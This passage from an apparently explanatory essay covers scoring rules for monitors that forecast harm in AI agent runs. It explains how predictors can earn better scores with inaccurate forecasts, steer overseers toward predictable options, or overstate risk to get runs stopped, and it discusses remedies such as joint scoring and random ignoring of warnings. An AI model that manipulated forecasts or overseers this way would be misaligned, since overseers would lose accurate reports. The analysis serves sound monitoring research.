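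Because of the negative value, the corrected log penalty on an unflagged run falls without limit as the forecast approaches zero. About a third of tests with 1,000 runs would contain no flagged run, and a forecast of zero would get an infinitely good score in those tests. A corrected Brier score avoids this because it is bounded. Announcing a minimum forecast in advance also avoids it.

The hand-checked labels can be wrong too. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that the estimated error rates then measure how often the judge agrees with the human checker. If the human's error rates are known, the evaluator can correct for them, provided the judge and the human make their errors independently. Independence seems doubtful when an agent conceals what it did, since the same cover story could fool both.

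When nobody can check the labels, Liu and Chen estimate the error rates from several forecasters' reports. *Replication Markets* (2020), a project that forecast whether published studies would replicate, used such a method because only a small fraction of the studies could be repeated. The method would be riskier if the forecasters were language models, because models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes.

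### When a warning prevents the harm

Perfect labels don't help if the forecast changes what the agent can do. In the mixed batch, the discerning predictor gives a 50% risk of harm to each of the 20 runs with planted instructions. If the overseer stops every run with a forecast of at least 1%, all 20 end without harm, and each adds 0.25 to the predictor's total Brier penalty.

A forecast of exactly 1% would also have stopped these runs, with a penalty of only 0.0001 each. At 0.9%, the runs would have continued, half would have ended in harm, and the average penalty would have been 0.49. A predictor therefore gets the smallest penalty by forecasting the lowest probability that still stops the run.

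Recall is even more misleading. If a monitor prevents nine harms out of ten, the record contains only the one it missed, so its measured recall is zero.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives an example where the incentive leads to avoidable deaths. A hospital gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without extra care and a 20% risk with it. No forecast is accurate for these patients, because any forecast above 70% lowers the risk to 20%, and any other leaves it at 90%. A forecast of exactly 70% gets the best expected score, but it is too low for them to receive the extra care.

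### Why proper scores stop rewarding accuracy

Even when an accurate forecast exists, it may not score best. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues call a forecast a *fixed point* if it is still accurate after publication. They prove that for every strictly proper score, some situations have exactly one fixed point but another forecast scores better. They also show that, under mild conditions, the best-scoring forecast in a randomly drawn situation is almost never a fixed point, leaving aside forecasts that give some outcome zero probability.

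When a forecast affects the outcome, an inaccurate forecast can score better than an accurate one. Suppose the agent can read the forecast and takes it as a hint, so that a forecast of q makes the risk of harm 0.8% + 0.2q. A forecast of 1% is accurate, because it makes the risk 1%. If r is the risk after publication, the expected Brier penalty is (q − r)² + r(1 − r), as in the first section. This is 0.0099 for the accurate forecast. A forecast of zero lowers the risk to 0.8% and has a penalty of only 0.0080. Under the log score, a forecast of zero has an infinite expected penalty, but the forecast with the best expected score is still inaccurate. It is about 0.42%, which makes the actual risk about 0.88%.

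In earlier sections, a predictor couldn't change the second term, r(1 − r). Now it can, and it scores better by making the outcome more predictable. When harm is rare, the predictor improves its score by making harm rarer, which happens to favour safety even though it spoils the forecast. When harm is more likely than not, as for the hospital's untreated patients, the predictor improves its score by making harm even more likely.

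The possible error grows with the forecast's influence. A result of Oesterheld and colleagues implies that when the risk changes by a fraction a of any change in the forecast, the best report under the Brier score can be wrong by up to a/2. In the example, a is 0.2, so the error can be as large as 10 percentage points. In their simulations of 948 random situations with five possible outcomes, the average straight-line distance between the best report and the true distribution was 0.10.

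With two outcomes, a suitable score can make this error arbitrarily small. But Oesterheld and colleagues show that such a score must make accuracy exponentially more important at some probabilities than at others, so a predictor would have little reason to be accurate over part of the range. With three or more outcomes, no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small if we know only a limit on the forecast's influence. The error is therefore harder to limit in a forecast over a list of actions than in a single probability of harm.

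They suggest changing how the predictor learns. If training treats the observed outcomes as given and doesn't reward the predictor for influencing them, the predictor can settle on a fixed point, though which one may depend on where it starts. The hospital example has no fixed point, and Hudson notes that ordinary training would make the predictions swing back and forth across the 70% threshold.

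### Joint scores and withheld warnings

Another approach is to ask the predictor what would happen under each response the overseer could choose, such as letting the run continue or stopping it. The overseer's choice then no longer makes a forecast inaccurate. But only the chosen response's outcome is observed, so a predictor can improve its score by steering the overseer toward the response whose result is easiest to predict.

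Hudson recounts an example by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm. The first of two options has a 50% chance of a good result and the second has a 25% chance. A predictor that reports both honestly has an expected log penalty of 0.69, because the decision maker takes the first option. If the predictor claims that the first option has only a 20% chance, the decision maker takes the second and the expected penalty falls to 0.56.

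Hudson's remedy is to score at least two predictors against each other. Each predictor's score is its own penalty minus the average penalty of the others. If all predictors forecast a more predictable option honestly, steering the decision maker toward it lowers every predictor's penalty equally, so no predictor gains. Hudson proves that with a suitable decision rule, the decision maker takes the best option in every equilibrium, and the predictors report honestly about that option. An equilibrium is a set of reports that no predictor gains by changing alone. Among scores that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum scores like these can achieve this result.

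The proof assumes that all the predictors know the true probabilities. Two copies of one model might instead make the same mistake, and both would then score zero, as they would if both were right. An earlier version, *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024), reports experiments in a simulated world with eight actions and eight outcomes. Joint scoring improved accuracy over all actions. Without it, the models became less accurate about actions that the decision maker didn't take, and the decision maker's results stopped improving earlier and at a lower level. Nobody appears to have tested joint scoring for overseeing real agents.

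An evaluator can also have the overseer ignore some warnings at random. Suppose the overseer ignores one warning in ten, and the evaluator counts each of those runs ten times and leaves out the runs that the overseer stopped. In the mixed batch, about two of the 20 warned runs then continue and one ends in harm. The discerning predictor's expected Brier penalty returns to 0.0050, its value when nobody intervenes. This works because a run's average weight is 1 whether or not it got a warning.

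This allows one preventable harm in every 1,000 runs. That may be acceptable if the harm is a deleted file with a backup, but not if it is a leak of medical records. Hudson notes that decision makers often can't commit to choosing at random when some of the actions are very bad, and shows that joint scoring lets them randomise only among acceptable ones. For dangerous actions, letting a copy of the run continue in a sandbox is safer, if the sandbox is realistic enough.

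### Scoring runs cut short

Runs also end early when they reach a step limit. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026) scores the forecasts of success that an agent gives at every step, applying a proper score to each one and adding up the results with weights fixed in advance. Averaging the forecasts before scoring them would reward exaggeration. Suppose the true chance of success is 50% at the first step and then moves to 70% or 30%. Honest forecasts would average 60% or 40%, so a forecaster could score better by reporting 90% or 10% at the second step, which brings the average to 70% or 30%.

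For a run cut short, they replace the missing outcome with the probability that the run would have succeeded if it had continued, which they estimate by resuming it several times. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several searches, they took runs that had reached the seven-step limit and continued each up to ten times. For the 87 runs with enough usable continuations, the average chance of success was 24%. About two thirds of these runs never succeeded, while 23% succeeded more than half the time.

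When restarting is impossible, Raghu and colleagues suggest a simpler score that counts every unfinished run as a failure. They show that this score rewards a different forecast, the probability of succeeding before the cutoff. On the HotpotQA runs, the average log penalty for the agent's recalibrated confidence was 0.47 with the simpler score and 0.57 with the estimated chances. For the agent's raw, overconfident reports, the simpler score's penalty was too high, at 1.93 compared with 1.29. Similarly, an evaluator who counts every stopped run as harmless rewards forecasts of harm that are too low.

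Their theorem for the exact score assumes that, for a given task, the limit doesn't depend on when the run would have finished. It also assumes that stopping the run gives no information about the outcome beyond what the recorded run shows. A fixed limit on steps plausibly meets both conditions. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, they excluded the 192 of 500 runs that ended because the agent produced malformed output, since such failures are probably related to the agent's chances of success.

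Raghu and colleagues also rule out stops by a monitor. This seems too strict if the monitor sees only the recorded run, because its decision then adds no information about the outcome. Their proof relies only on the decision adding no such information, so the exact score should still work if the evaluator can restart the stopped runs. It would fail if a person stopped a run because of something outside the record, such as a phone call from the user.

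If the forecasts being scored trigger the stop, a predictor can also lower its penalty by overstating the risk. The weights in the theorem cover the full run, so the steps after a stop add no penalty. Suppose a run has ten equally weighted steps and a constant 0.4% risk of eventual harm. A predictor that correctly reports 0.4% at every step has an expected log penalty of 0.026. A predictor that falsely reports 1% at the first step gets the run stopped and has a penalty of only 0.003. The evaluator can remove this incentive by scoring one forecast per run, at a step chosen in advance, or by continuing the stopped run in a sandbox and scoring the remaining steps too.
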